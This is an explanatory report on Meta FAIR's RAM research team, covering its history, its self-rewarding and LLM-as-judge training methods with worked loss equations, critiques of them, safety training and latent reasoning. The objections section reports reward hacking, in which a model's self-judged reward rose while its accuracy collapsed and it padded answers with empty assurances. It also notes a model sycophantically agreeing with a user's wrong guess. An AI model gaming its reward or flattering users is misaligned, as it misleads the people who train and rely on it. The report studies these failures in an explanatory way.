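# Jason Weston's research team at Meta FAIR: reasoning, alignment and memory in language models

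## Who is in Weston's team, where did it come from, and how does it relate to Llama?

Jason Weston is a machine-learning researcher at Meta who leads a group studying how large language models can learn to reason, use memory and do what people ask. The group is called RAM, for Reasoning, Alignment, Memory, and is part of FAIR, the Fundamental AI Research laboratory that Facebook (now Meta) set up in 2013. The group's best-known papers describe language models that write their own training data and grade their own answers. Until about 2023, Weston and several others in the group mainly built chatbots.

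Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Post-training is all the training after that, in which the model learns to follow instructions, give the kind of answer people prefer and handle particular skills such as coding. Most of the team's work since 2023 concerns post-training. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. LLM-as-a-Judge means using a language model, prompted or trained for the purpose, to score or compare answers, which may be its own.

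### The people

Weston earned a PhD in machine learning in 2000 at Royal Holloway, University of London, and at AT&T Research, where Vladimir Vapnik was one of the advisers. Weston then worked at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, NEC Labs America and, until 2014, Google, according to *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models*, McGill NLP's notice for a talk Weston gave in July 2024. A 2008 paper with Ronan Collobert, on a single neural network that learns several language tasks together, later won a Test of Time Award. Columbia University's *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2025) lists Weston in December 2025 as a research scientist at Facebook in New York and a visiting research professor at New York University (NYU).

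Sainbayar Sukhbaatar has written papers with Weston since 2015. Meta describes Sukhbaatar as a FAIR research scientist with an NYU doctorate, interested in machine-learning algorithms that can reason and remember. Xian Li, another regular co-author, was first author of the 2023 paper on instruction backtranslation, a way to turn ordinary web text into training examples.

The best guides to the rest of the team's membership are lists of names attached to its own work. The twelve maintainers of Meta's *RAM* repository, where the team publishes its code, are Weston, Sukhbaatar, Li, Olga Golovneva, Ilia Kulikov, Janice Lan, Richard Pang, Tianlu Wang, Jing Xu, Jane Dwivedi-Yu, Ping Yu and Weizhe Yuan. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, has a copy last refreshed in September 2025 that lists the same twelve.

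Meta's *Autodata*, an April 2026 post on AI agents that produce training data, gives a newer list. Six of the twelve maintainers contributed to the project: Weston, Sukhbaatar, Li, Golovneva, Kulikov and Yuan. The other eight contributors were Chenxi Whitehouse, Tianhao Wu, Swarnadeep Saha, Eryk Helenowski, Jack Lanchantin, Yoram Bachrach, Jakob Foerster and Han Fang. Saha joined FAIR in August 2024, after a doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and works with Weston on reward models, which score answers during training. Foerster and Weston co-wrote *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), which lists both at FAIR. Jing Xu and Ping Yu are not on the *Autodata* list, but it covers only one project, so their absence doesn't suggest that either has left.

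### From memory to chatbots to post-training

Memory is the oldest of the three subjects in the team's name. In *Memory Networks*, which Weston, Sumit Chopra and Antoine Bordes presented in 2015, a neural network writes each incoming sentence to a slot in an external store. Given a question, it scores every slot and picks the best match, then uses the question and that match to find a second slot. It produces an answer from what it has retrieved. Training it required labels marking which sentences mattered. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015), by Sukhbaatar, Arthur Szlam, Weston and Rob Fergus, removed the need for those labels. Their network weights its attention across all the slots, repeats the lookup several times, and learns the weights from questions and answers alone.

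The work then shifted to conversation. Meta's *Jason Weston* page lists dialogue papers from 2018 to 2020 on giving chatbots a consistent persona, blending several conversational skills in one system, and studying what people judge to be a good conversation. Two papers from 2019 look like early versions of the later programme. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Braden Hancock, Weston and colleagues had a chatbot estimate how satisfied its user was. If the user seemed satisfied, the user's replies became new training examples; if not, the chatbot asked what it should have said and learned from the answer. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Emily Dinan, Weston and colleagues paid people to write offensive messages that a safety classifier would miss, retrained the classifier on those messages, and repeated the process.

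BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to the American public in August 2022, combined these lines of research in one chatbot. It had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet, and kept a long-term memory of what users told it. Users could also mark its replies as good or bad. Its follow-up in June 2023, BlenderBot 3x, was trained on conversations and feedback from consenting users. Some of them helped to teach the chatbot while others tried to provoke toxic replies, so much of the research went into telling the two groups apart. Human raters preferred the retrained chatbot to its predecessor, and its replies were safer in difficult conversations.

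The subject changed within months. Instruction backtranslation appeared in August 2023, Chain-of-Verification (a model checks its own draft for factual errors) in September, and System 2 Attention (a model first strips irrelevant text from its prompt) in November. None of these is specifically about chatbots. Someone at Meta created the RAM repository on 9 December 2023. An early, commented-out part of its README, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, lists two projects, System 2 Attention and the Pairwise Cringe Loss. The second builds directly on work from the dialogue years. The original Cringe Loss, by Leo Adolphs, Weston and colleagues, trained a model on examples of what it should *not* say and was tested on safe generation and open-domain dialogue, among other tasks. The pairwise version applies the idea to preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better.

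The dialogue group's work on learning from feedback carried over to RAM almost intact, except that BlenderBot's feedback came from people, while the team's later methods increasingly get it from a model. Work on memory also continued, though the term now covers how a model attends to its prompt as well as stores of facts. The link between the dialogue group's safety work and RAM's alignment work is looser. Safety mostly meant stopping a chatbot from being offensive, whereas "alignment" in RAM's papers usually means producing answers that people, or a judge standing in for them, would prefer.

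Weston's team may have turned away from chatbots because of ChatGPT and Llama. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after Meta released BlenderBot 3, and Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023. After that, a general model that followed instructions could do most of what a purpose-built research chatbot did, and a small group inside Meta had a strong model to experiment on. This explanation is inferred from the timing. Weston gives no reason for the change in his talk abstracts of 2024 and 2025, and he may have had other reasons.

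### The agenda in the team's words

Meta advertises for researchers to join RAM with a description of its aim broad enough that it would fit many groups in the field. Meta's *Fundamental AI Researcher* (2026), a notice dated 30 April, refers to "learning algorithms with enhanced reasoning, memory and alignment methods" and lists current projects as better learning objectives, self-supervised objectives, higher-level reasoning and new memory techniques. Meta also expects recruits to publish and to release their code, according to a fuller copy of the advertisement.

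Weston's talks are more specific, and their subject changed during 2024. In July he spoke about "self-alignment", which McGill NLP summarises as models learning by themselves to do better at tasks relevant to people. The talk covered four papers, including *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, in which the model that writes the answers also scores them. In December he gave a keynote on reasoning, *Self-Training Methods for System 2 Reasoning*, at a workshop of the NeurIPS conference (Weston, 2024).

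The term "System 2" comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. A student's notes on Weston's 2025 lecture for an online Berkeley course, posted by ayush111111 as *Learning to self Improve & reason with llms*, apply the distinction to language models. In the notes, a model in System 1 mode outputs its answer directly, by association, and spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. This mode is linked to hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In System 2 mode, the model calls on System 1 many times to plan, search or verify, and can use more computation on harder problems. A chain of thought is the simplest case. The analogy is loose, since the same network does both kinds of work and the difference lies in how much it writes before answering. This means that work can move from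 one mode to the other. *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, a 2024 paper by Ping Yu, Jing Xu, Weston and Kulikov, trains a model to skip the written steps and directly give the answer that deliberate methods would reach.

The latest and most ambitious statement is Columbia University's *Self-Improvement of LLMs* (2025), the abstract for a 12 December talk by Weston. In it, Weston observes that a classical learning algorithm updates a model's weights but leaves its training data, its objective and the algorithm itself fixed, and argues that a fully intelligent system will be able to improve all of these. Weston describes three steps in that direction: models that set their own tasks, models that reward their own answers, and models that train themselves to reward better. In the same month, Weston and Foerster called self-improvement dangerous and argued that people and AI should improve together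 instead. Weston doesn't include that warning in the talk abstract, but does promise to discuss unresolved challenges.

### What went into Llama

Llama is a family of language models whose weights Meta lets outsiders download. In its first years, the team usually tested its methods on Llama models. Yuan and Pang's self-rewarding experiments started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the commented-out instructions in the RAM README include a step for converting Llama weights before running the code. Llama was a natural choice because these methods change a model's weights, which requires access to them, and because it came from the same company. As a result, much of the early evidence comes from one family of models.

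The fullest public record of the team's involvement in Llama is the Llama 3 paper of July 2024, which names everyone who worked on the project for at least a fifth of its duration. It lists several of Weston's earlier co-authors, but none of RAM's twelve maintainers appears there or in the acknowledgements. Emily Dinan and Eric Michael Smith, who worked on the dialogue papers, were core contributors, meaning that they worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project's duration. So was Roberta Raileanu, who wrote a 2024 paper with Weston on teaching models to use new tools. Braden Hancock, who worked on the self-feeding chatbot, was a contributor.

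One method does have a documented path. Grattafiori and colleagues post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each ending with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They added a term to the DPO loss and described it as similar to one from Pang and colleagues (2024). That paper is *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by Pang, Yuan, Kyunghyun Cho, He He, Sukhbaatar and Weston, which had appeared three months earlier. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the combined loss is

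loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ) − 0.2 · log π(y⁺|x)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, σ is the logistic function and β, which Meta set to 0.1, controls how strongly the comparison counts. The first part is ordinary DPO, which depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%, and training takes the chosen answer down to 5% and the rejected one down to 1%. The gap has widened and the DPO loss has fallen, yet the model is now half as likely to write the chosen answer. The last term penalises this because it grows whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable. Meta's engineers reported that it stabilised training and kept the model's output in the right format. They also cited a second group, Arka Pal and colleagues,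 for the same benefit, so the credit is shared. The term was a small part of the very large training recipe for models that Meta released.

Other parts of the recipe only resemble the team's work. For programming data, Grattafiori and colleagues used a procedure they call backtranslation, in which Llama 3 explains a piece of code, tries to rebuild the code from the explanation alone, and then judges how close the result is to the original. Instruction backtranslation also works backwards from an existing text, but they do not cite it, nor do they cite *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Chain-of-Verification or System 2 Attention. Earlier versions of Llama 3 also judged code, giving one point for correctness and one for style, and at first Meta kept only answers with both points. Benchmark results got worse because this filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems, so the engineers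 revised some of the hardest answers until they passed. Using a model as judge was common practice by 2024, and Meta could have done all this without drawing on the team's work. The main reward model was trained on human preferences, with new annotations in every round.

One result in the paper is evidence against a simple version of the team's programme, in which a model improves by training on its own output. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved at coding when they trained on data from a larger model, but the 405-billion-parameter model gained nothing from its own output and sometimes got worse. Meta therefore added an outside check. It generated about a million coding dialogues, ran the code through a parser and a set of tests, let the model correct its failures, and kept only the dialogues that passed. The result does not refute self-rewarding, because it concerns code and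 because self-rewarding learns from comparisons between answers instead of simply copying the model's output.

Weston's team later worked directly with Meta GenAI, the company's product-side generative AI division. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models on competition mathematics. Nine of its fourteen authors listed Meta GenAI as their affiliation, and four listed FAIR: Weston, Sukhbaatar, Tianhao Wu and Yuandong Tian. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. A simple rule checks each final answer against the known one, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judges whether each step of the chain of thought is right. Training then makes good steps and answers more likely and bad ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 53.4% to 63.2%. The paper does not indicate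 that the method was used in a Llama release.

### FAIR after the 2025 reorganisation

In the summer of 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR became one of its four parts, alongside TBD Lab, a small group that trains the company's largest models. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but none from TBD Lab. Meta kept hiring for its frontier work, and Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reported another senior recruit to Superintelligence Labs in August 2026. Meta's newer models are called Muse, and Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, described the models and their assistant as successfully launched by September.

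FAIR survived all this, and apparently RAM did too. The April 2026 advertisement names the team, and Meta's *Research Scientist, AI, Formal and informal Reasoning* (2026), dated 26 August, is for a job at FAIR in Paris. Job boards repost old notices, so these dates are weaker evidence than the *Autodata* post, which shows Weston, Sukhbaatar and a dozen colleagues at work in April. FAIR's purpose may be changing. Meta's *Research Scientist, FAIR* (2026), a Paris vacancy from March, requires work "for both product and frontier model efforts", which is more applied than the new science described in the RAM notice. Han Fang, a co-author of *Step-KTO* from the GenAI side, also contributed to *Autodata*, so the old division between research and product did not prevent collaboration there.

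*Autodata* uses no Llama or Muse models, or any others from Meta. Meta's researchers used Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to direct the work, write the questions and judge the answers. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, one with 397 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, attempted the questions. The team then trained the smaller one, using rewards from Kimi-K2.6. The project shows that by 2026 the team could do its main line of research without Meta's models, though a single project cannot establish a policy. Using these models also makes the results easier for outsiders to check, since anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights.

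## How does the team train models on their own judgements?

The earliest method of this kind is instruction backtranslation, from August 2023, in which a model writes instructions for answers that people have already written. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) assumed that some web text would make a good answer to an instruction that nobody had written. They began with 3,200 pairs of instructions and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. They used these pairs to train one copy of Llama to answer instructions and another to guess the instruction from the answer. The second copy then wrote an instruction for each of about 502,000 passages from the web.

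Many of these pairs were poor, so the copy that answers instructions rated each one out of five. Li and colleagues trained a new model on the best pairs and the original 3,200, then had the new model rate all the pairs again. After this second round they kept 41,821 pairs. Adding more selected pairs kept improving the model, but adding unselected pairs didn't help, however many they used. The 65-billion-parameter version beat an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, won 71.8%.

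### Self-rewarding, step by step

In January 2024 Yuan and colleagues went further and had the model write the answers too. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama 2 70B on 3,200 Open Assistant examples, plus 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, Yuan and colleagues took answers that people had ranked, had a model score them with reasons, and kept the scores that matched the human order.
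2. Generate new prompts in the style of existing ones. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, does this.
3. Have the model in training write four answers to each prompt.
4. Have the same model score each answer out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average counts.
5. Make a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If their scores are equal, drop the prompt.
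6. Train on the pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the new model.

Suppose a prompt asks how to keep bread fresh, and the four answers have average scores of 4.33, 3.67, 3.33 and 2.33. The first becomes the chosen answer and the last becomes the rejected one, without anyone checking whether the advice in the first works. The middle two aren't used in training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO. It uses a standard statistical model of preference, in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the hidden rewards of the two answers and σ turns their difference into a probability. The usual approach was to estimate the rewards with one model and then train another to maximise them without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can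 be recovered from the model that best meets this goal. The reward equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π and π₀ are again the answer's probabilities under the trained model and its frozen reference copy. The prompt term cancels in the difference between two rewards, so DPO needs no separate reward model. The resulting loss is the first part of the Llama 3 loss, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the values of β · log(π/π₀) for the chosen and rejected answers.

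In the example, r⁺ belongs to the answer that scored 4.33 and r⁻ to the one that scored 2.33. Each logarithm measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. A smaller value lets the model move further from its starting point.

At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the two logarithms differ by 1.386 and the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in the next update. The loss does not depend on the size of the gap between the judge's scores, so a pair scored 4.33 and 2.33 counts as much as one scored 4.33 and 4.00.

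Yuan and colleagues reported these results, where round 1 is the model after step 1, before it has trained on any of its own judgements:

| Round | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to judge whether a model's answer to each of 805 prompts is better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The third-round model scored higher than Claude 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4. That was impressive in early 2024 for a model trained on so few human examples, though all these models are now several generations old.

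Most of the improvement in judging came before self-training. A model trained only to follow instructions agreed with the human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding the judging examples, which rely on human rankings, raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training added only three percentage points. The model's answers also more than doubled in length, and this version of the benchmark did not correct for this. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3% in round 1 to 57.7% in round 3. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

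### Training a better judge

After step 1, self-rewarding trains the model only on answers, so any improvement in its judging is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from FAIR, Berkeley and New York University, also trains the model as a judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer eleven times. The researchers take the answer whose scores vary most and have the model compare its judgements of that answer, two at a time. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair, and the researchers use DPO to train the model on these pairs alongside the usual pairs of answers.

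Over four rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, now corrected for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples raised it to 25.5%, and ordinary self-rewarding with a control on length raised it to 35.5%. Having the model judge its own judgements added the remaining 3.9 points, so most of the gain did not depend on this new step.

Training the model on its own judgements also introduced a bias toward high scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the model picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to tell good answers apart. In the last two rounds, the researchers trained the model only on pairs of answers.

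Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided this problem by building pairs of answers in which they already knew which was better. Mistral's open model Mixtral answered a real user's instruction, then wrote a similar but different instruction and answered that one. The second answer may be well written, but it responds to the wrong instruction. Mixtral compared each pair up to fifteen times in the first round of training, and the latest version of the judge did so in later rounds. Wang and colleagues trained the judge, which was based on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on the reasoning that had reached the right verdict. Each round started again from the original Llama model, so faults in one version's weights did not pass directly to the next.

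After five rounds, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. A judge trained in a similar way on human labels reached 85.6%. Agreement with people on another test, MT-Bench, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same method for 17,000 prompts and added 5,000 mathematics problems, where the worse answer is one with the wrong result. They trained the judge by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

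Any such algorithm has to decide whether a reward is better or worse than expected. The older standard, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the rest. An output with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge writes four verdicts on one pair. Three are right and get a reward of 1, and the fourth is wrong and gets 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training makes the reasoning behind the right verdicts more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong one much less likely. If the verdicts are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*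 (2025) notes that GRPO therefore tends to use many more samples per prompt than PPO.

The quantity that GRPO maximises, in the form given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is the average over the group of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here ρ is the output's probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was sampled. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band in one update. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO trains on pairs prepared in advance, whereas GRPO scores new outputs as the model changes.

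Whitehouse and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6% on PPE, a large benchmark for judges. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge from the team that used DPO on the same data, scored 67.9%, so the change of algorithm helped modestly. On the half of PPE where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the new judge scored 72.9%, compared with 65.7% for the original Llama. On the other half, where pairs are ranked by human preference, it scored 66.3%, compared with Llama's 65.9%. People disagree about preferences, which limits any judge's score, and even the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0% on this half. Still, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, training on constructed pairs taught the model to recognise wrong answers far better than it taught the model what people like.

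The order of the answers still affected the judges' verdicts. On JudgeBench, a harder test, the 70-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict in 20.6% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Rewarding the 8-billion-parameter judge only when it reached the right verdict in both orders reduced such reversals on PPE's correctness half from 36.8% to 28.7%. A version that scores one answer at a time cannot have this bias, but it gave tied scores to 9.4% of the pairs.

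### Objections and replies

A common worry is that models prefer their own writing. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports some self-preference in every judge it tested, all of which handle images as well as text. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports mixed results. Compared with other judges, Gemma and Llama favoured output from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while Qwen rated its own family 2.8 points lower. A model's general preference for its own writing should do little harm in self-rewarding, because all the competing answers come from that model. A preference for one style can do more harm because it affects which answer wins.

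Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for such a preference by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models through post-training. The models' stories became more predictable, but their judgements hardly shifted towards predictable stories. The shift was probably at most about five percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most. Training also made their judgements depend more on a story's length and on the order in which the stories appeared.

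*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* partly limits the growth in answer length. It uses the shortest of the answers that score near the top as the chosen answer, and the longest of those near the bottom as the rejected one. The model's average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters over the whole experiment. It would have reached 2,212 without this control in the fourth round.

The objection that a model trained on its own judgements will reinforce its own mistakes is harder to answer. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over repeated rounds. However, the reward in their proof is the probability that the model gives to its own answer, whereas Yuan and colleagues' judge applies a written rubric. A round fails, under the theorem's definition, only when the model gives its most likely answer a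 probability of one half or less, so a model that is confidently wrong would pass. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a less reassuring 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training amplifies a model's existing biases if its learning from context approximates Bayesian inference. The two results are compatible, because in both the model moves towards outputs it already gives a high probability.

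Models trained on their own judgements can collapse. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. Collapse mostly meant giving the same letter to every question. In runs that began with varied answers, the model collapsed when a bonus for variety was 20% below a threshold predicted by theory, but not when the bonus was about 20% above it.

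The most informative independent test is by Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. The reward was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching a model trained with the true answers. With further training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed, and the model filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent it, but showing the judge the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely did.

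Rentschler and Roberts did not replicate the team's method, and they trained for far longer than three rounds of DPO. Yuan and colleagues had left open whether reward hacking could occur in their setup. The 1% result supports the team's later move to training the judge on verdicts known in advance, as both *Self-Taught Evaluators* and *J1* do.

Gains also tend to shrink early. Yuan and colleagues stopped after three rounds and expected the improvement to level off. Wang and colleagues' judge gained 8.5 points on RewardBench in its first round and 0.6 in its fifth. This is partly because good answers soon get similar high scores on the five-point scale. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests using finer scores or comparing answers directly. For mathematics, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a solution, which allows finer distinctions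 than a single overall score.

Models also judge many of the evaluations. GPT-4 decides the results on AlpacaEval 2, and Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to choose when to stop training in each round. If these judges share the trained model's biases, its scores will be too high. Yuan and colleagues also ran a blind test in which three of the authors compared answers to 50 prompts, and the later rounds did better there too. This supports their results, but the test was small and the judges were not independent. The best evidence comes from questions with known answers. Those results favour *J1* but give little sign that self-rewarding made the original Llama 2 model more knowledgeable or better at reasoning.

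### What "alignment" means in these papers

The team usually uses "alignment" to mean giving answers that people would prefer, and the five-point rubric shows what this can leave out. The rubric has no point for honesty, declining a dangerous request or admitting uncertainty, and an answer can earn the fifth point for seeming expert. Yuan and colleagues left safety evaluation for future work. These experiments also don't test whether a model deceives its developers or pursues goals they did not intend, which is what many safety researchers mean by misalignment.

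A smaller part of the team's work deals with harmful answers. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to work together. One answers the user. The other checks whether the answer is unsafe or refuses a harmless request, and if so writes advice for a second attempt. The answering model earns a reward when its answer has neither fault. The adviser's main reward is based on how much the second attempt improves on the first, and it receives this only if it diagnosed the first attempt correctly. Weston is a co-author, as is Eric Michael Smith, who worked on the team's earlier dialogue research.

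On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training a single model with the same reward reduced unsafe answers to 13.2% and refusals to 11.9%, so the adviser helped more against attacks than with needless refusals. Llama Guard 4, a safety filter, cut unsafe answers to 16.0% but raised needless refusals to 48.7%, because it can only block an answer, while the adviser can help repair it.

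The adviser rarely stepped in on ordinary requests, doing so for 6.7% of AlpacaEval prompts. Its explanations also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a stock sentence based on the correct diagnosis, without retraining the models, the refusal rate on OR-Bench was 28.2%. Another language model assigned the "unsafe" and "needless refusal" labels that determined the rewards, so this safety training also depends on how well that model judges.

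## What has the team found about reasoning and memory?

In the autumn of 2023, the team tried to improve reasoning through prompting alone. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, worked on a familiar weakness of language models, that irrelevant remarks in a prompt can sway their answers. In one example, the user asks which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and hesitantly guesses Johnny Depp. Llama-2-70B-chat agreed and congratulated the user. With System 2 Attention, the model first rewrites the prompt to leave out opinions and irrelevant text, then answers the new version without seeing the original. Using this method, it correctly named Keanu Reeves. On 200 trivia prompts with remarks of this kind, the method raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%. Without the remarks, the model scored 82.0%.

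*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the facts in it, answers those questions, and revises the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that this method reduces hallucinations, but notes that the model can check its answer only against its own knowledge, so it may confirm its mistakes in a specialised field such as engineering.

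Both methods cost extra computation every time someone asks a question. The team soon put more of its effort into training.

### Learning from an answer key

Self-rewarding did little to improve mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used an answer key instead of the model's ratings of its own answers. Llama-2-70B-chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. For each problem, the researchers drew ten pairs of solutions, one with the right final answer and one without, regardless of the quality of the steps. They trained the model to prefer the right solution in each pair, then repeated the process with the new model.

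The loss adds a term to DPO that rewards the model for making the winning solution more probable. Llama 3's developers also used this term. Without it, the winning solutions became less probable during training. After one round of training on the same pairs, accuracy on GSM8K was 61.8% with DPO alone and 73.1% with the extra term. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DPO alone left accuracy almost unchanged at 12.4%.

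Training only on the winning solutions was not enough either. It reached 65.2% on GSM8K and made the losing solutions more probable too, presumably because right and wrong solutions to a problem share much of their wording. The model needs the losing solutions to learn what to avoid, and the extra term to keep the winning ones probable.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
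| GSM8K | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | not run |

Pang and colleagues' model gained 26 points on GSM8K over its rounds of training, while Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, also based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, lost 2.6. The comparison is not quite fair, because Pang and colleagues trained on GSM8K's own practice problems and Yuan and colleagues trained on general instructions. Still, an answer key has an advantage over a judge because it doesn't change as the model changes, and its scores don't depend on how long or confident a solution is.

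Judging reasoning by its final answer can reward lucky guesses. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, has about four options per question, so a guess is right roughly a quarter of the time, and the bad reasoning behind it is then treated as a good example. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge still rose from 77.8% to 86.7%. The bigger limitation is that most requests have no answer key, so the team still needed judges.

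### Reasoning without words

A chain of thought requires a model to put each reasoning step into words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that requirement with a method called Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought). At each position, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its last hidden state. Normally it uses this to choose a word, which becomes the next input. In Coconut's latent mode, the hidden state itself becomes the next input. After a fixed number of these steps, the model returns to ordinary text and gives its answer.

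The model still has to learn from written reasoning. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on ordinary chains of thought. They then replaced the first written step with one or two hidden states, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. When they skipped this gradual replacement, accuracy on GSM8K was 14.4%, lower than the 16.5% for a model trained to answer without reasoning.

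| Test | Written reasoning | No reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.9% (25 tokens) | 16.5% (2 tokens) | 34.1% (8 tokens) |
| ProntoQA | 98.8% (93 tokens) | 93.8% (3 tokens) | 99.8% (9 tokens) |
| ProsQA | 77.5% (49 tokens) | 76.7% (8 tokens) | 97.0% (14 tokens) |

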